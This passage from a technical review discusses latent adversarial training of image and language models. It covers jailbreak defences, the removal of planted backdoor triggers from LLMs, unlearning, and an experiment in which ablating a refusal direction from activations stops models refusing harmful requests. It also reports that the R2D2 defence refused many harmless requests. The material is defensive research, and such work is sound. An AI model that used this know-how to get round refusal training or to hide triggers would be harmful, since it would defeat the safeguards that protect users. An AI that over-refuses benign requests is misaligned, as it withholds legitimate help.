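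Choosing a layer by its test results can make LAT look better than it is. Casper and colleagues tried different layers, looking for high clean and robust performance. For text classification, they averaged the clean score with the score on the human-written attacks, which were also the unseen attacks in the main test. Those attacks therefore seem to have influenced the choice of layer. Embedding perturbations don't require choosing a layer, so only LAT could benefit from chance differences between layers, and that alone might account for a gain of 1%.

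Most early layers did relatively well in that sweep, which reduces the risk somewhat. The ImageNet gain also looks too large to be mostly luck, though the paper gives no ImageNet layer sweep to test this. Choosing the layer using the attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues set aside for tuning would have avoided the problem.

Kumari and colleagues also reported results for the best layer on each dataset, but on CIFAR-10 they tested picking one of four layers at random at every training step. That network kept 53.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.8% for the best single layer, so choosing the best layer can't explain much of their gain on that dataset.

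### Plain and normalised bounds

A plain norm doesn't account for differences in scale between neurons: a change of 1 may be trivial for one and large for another. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a normalised bound. They limit the norm of a vector $\delta$, multiply each entry by the standard deviation of the corresponding neuron's activations in the batch, and add the result to the activations, so neurons that vary more get larger perturbations.

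They also set a minimum, $\alpha$, so that neurons whose activations barely vary are still perturbed a little. The published formula adds $\max(\delta\cdot\sigma,\alpha)$ to the activations, which would make every change positive, so they presumably applied the minimum to the standard deviations.

Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between the two bounds in any of the three tasks. This is a little surprising, because the normalised bound also stops a model from weakening the attack by enlarging its activations. Perhaps activations don't grow much in a short fine-tuning run. They also say that the size of a latent perturbation is still hard to interpret or choose on principle, and that LAT was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more effort to set up.

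### Continuous perturbations in language models

Latent perturbations are especially attractive for language models because searching for adversarial text takes so much computation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into an embedding. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. R2D2, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, searches for adversarial strings of tokens during training. A full search can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, and R2D2 needs a lot of computation even with shortcuts.

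Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings instead. The perturbation of each token has its own limit, between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Ten gradient steps look for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer $\hat y$ most likely. The model then trains to prefer a safe answer $y$ under that perturbation:

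$$\min_\theta\;-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The last term uses ordinary requests $x_u$ with useful answers $y_u$, because a model trained only on the first two terms can learn to refuse everything. A second version of the method replaces this term with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The resulting models resisted several kinds of text attack, although training had used only small changes to embeddings. These unseen attacks are a demanding test because appending or rewriting text is not a small change to the existing embeddings. In the best cases no attack succeeded, but each test used only 40 harmful requests, so a true success rate of up to about 7% could still produce no successes.

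Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs about 128 times as many passes through the model as their method to produce one adversarial example, and 299 times as many for all of training.

They also found that R2D2's robustness came partly from refusing too much. They wrote 40 harmless requests with the same grammar as the harmful ones, and the R2D2 model refused many of them. Models trained on embedding perturbations refused substantially fewer. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they used the chat format to measure safety but not usefulness.

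### Aiming at a known kind of failure

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extended the targeted attack to hidden layers. Casper and colleagues had let the adversary cause any error, but in targeted LAT the adversary makes a specific harmful answer more likely and the safe answer less likely. Training then does the reverse. The adversary perturbs only the activations for the prompt, at four layers spread through the model, each with its own Euclidean limit.

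They combined this with embedding perturbations and tested the models against six kinds of jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, prompts rewritten repeatedly by another model succeeded 14.3% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% after the combined method. The success rate of optimised strings added to the prompt fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. The model complied with 99.8% of benign requests, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

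Sheshadri and colleagues did not report results for a Llama 3 model trained with embedding perturbations alone, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from perturbing the hidden layers. They did report this comparison for Llama 2 7B. Embedding perturbations alone cut the success rate of every attack on that model to 4.3% or less, which left little room for improvement. Perturbing the hidden layers as well gave the best average robustness and raised compliance with benign requests from 94.4% to 96.2%, but the score on a test of conversational quality fell.

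The combined method took 9 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The saving in GPU hours over R2D2 was smaller, about 36-fold, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many can run at once.

Training against an adversary that aims at a specific answer seems to help against some attacks. When the adversary was untargeted and only tried to prevent a refusal, the model was about as robust to most attacks or slightly less so, but much less robust to optimised strings and to attacks that write the start of the answer for the model. Untargeted training did less harm to general performance.

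Targeted LAT also removed backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning left in place. In five language models with planted triggers, fine-tuning on preferred answers often did little, and in one case strengthened the backdoor. Adding LAT greatly improved the models' behaviour in all five, even when the researchers did not use the trigger. In one model, the harmlessness score with the trigger present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with fine-tuning alone and to 2.7 with LAT added.

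This looks much better than the mixed results of Casper and colleagues. The difference is probably that the adversary was directed to search for activations that produced harmful text, the same kind of output the backdoor would release. The trojans in the earlier study produced nonsense sentences, which the adversary was not directed to find. The targeted LAT results are therefore strong evidence of protection against unknown *triggers*, but weaker evidence for unknown *behaviours*.

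Sheshadri and colleagues tried a normalised bound too, in an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books. They rescaled the perturbations to fit the directions in which activations normally vary. The model forgot less than with a plain bound, but LAT raised its score on MMLU, a test of general ability, by 0.8 points instead of lowering it by 1.7. They changed the fine-tuning method at the same time, so the bound may not be responsible.

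All of these models can still be attacked. Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts that got past their Llama 3 model, and a small amount of retraining restored much of the knowledge that other models had been trained to forget. Retraining on two examples closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model when the models had been trained with LAT, compared with 74.7% without it.

### A refusal that is easier to locate

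Training on latent perturbations doesn't necessarily protect a model from someone who edits its activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each, they computed the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, removed this direction from the model's activations, and counted how often it still refused harmful requests.

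The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of them, the ordinary model 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to its own direction than ordinary training did, but the confidence intervals for those two models overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The gap between the LAT model and the embedding-trained model is much clearer.

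This is probably because LAT had concentrated refusal into fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the ordinary one. The direction from the LAT model was also the most damaging to all three models. It could transfer because all three had started from the same network, so their activations were still closely aligned.

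### Why perturbations that don't transfer can still help

Transfer matters when someone computes a perturbation on one model and uses it on another. LAT computes each perturbation on the current version of the model and trains that same model on it, so its effect on other models doesn't matter.

The two equivalent networks in the proof by Gupta and colleagues make this exact. Adding $\delta$ to the features changes the first network's score by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The same vector therefore has different effects, but if the limit is on Euclidean length, the worst loss is the same in both:

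$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x)+w\cdot\delta,\,y\big)=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x)+w\cdot Q\delta,\,y\big)$$

The two sides are equal because rotating the set of all vectors of length up to $\epsilon$ leaves the set unchanged. In the earlier example with a quarter turn, the vector (−1, 0) lowers only the first network's score, and (0, 1) lowers only the second's, by the same amount. LAT would find the right vector for each network and produce the same loss in both, even though neither vector transfers.

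Experiments on language models also suggest that perturbations don't need to transfer between models to be useful for training. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 artificial embeddings to jailbreak one model, but the embeddings had almost no effect when placed in front of prompts to other models with embeddings of the same size. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models on a related kind of perturbation, small changes to the embeddings already in the prompt, and the trained models resisted real text attacks. They didn't test whether their perturbations transfer, but their method doesn't require them to.

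So transferability is not necessary for useful training data. It may still help when the examples come from a separate, fixed network, as they do in ensemble adversarial training and in the training of NRP. Such an example has to transfer at least somewhat to be a strong attack on the model being trained, and that strength may be what makes it useful.

Transferability could have a separate benefit if examples that transfer reveal weaknesses that matter more for unseen attacks. The LAT results don't rule this out, because latent and pixel perturbations differ in many other ways. But the results weaken the argument that a feature-space attack must produce good training data because its examples fool other models.
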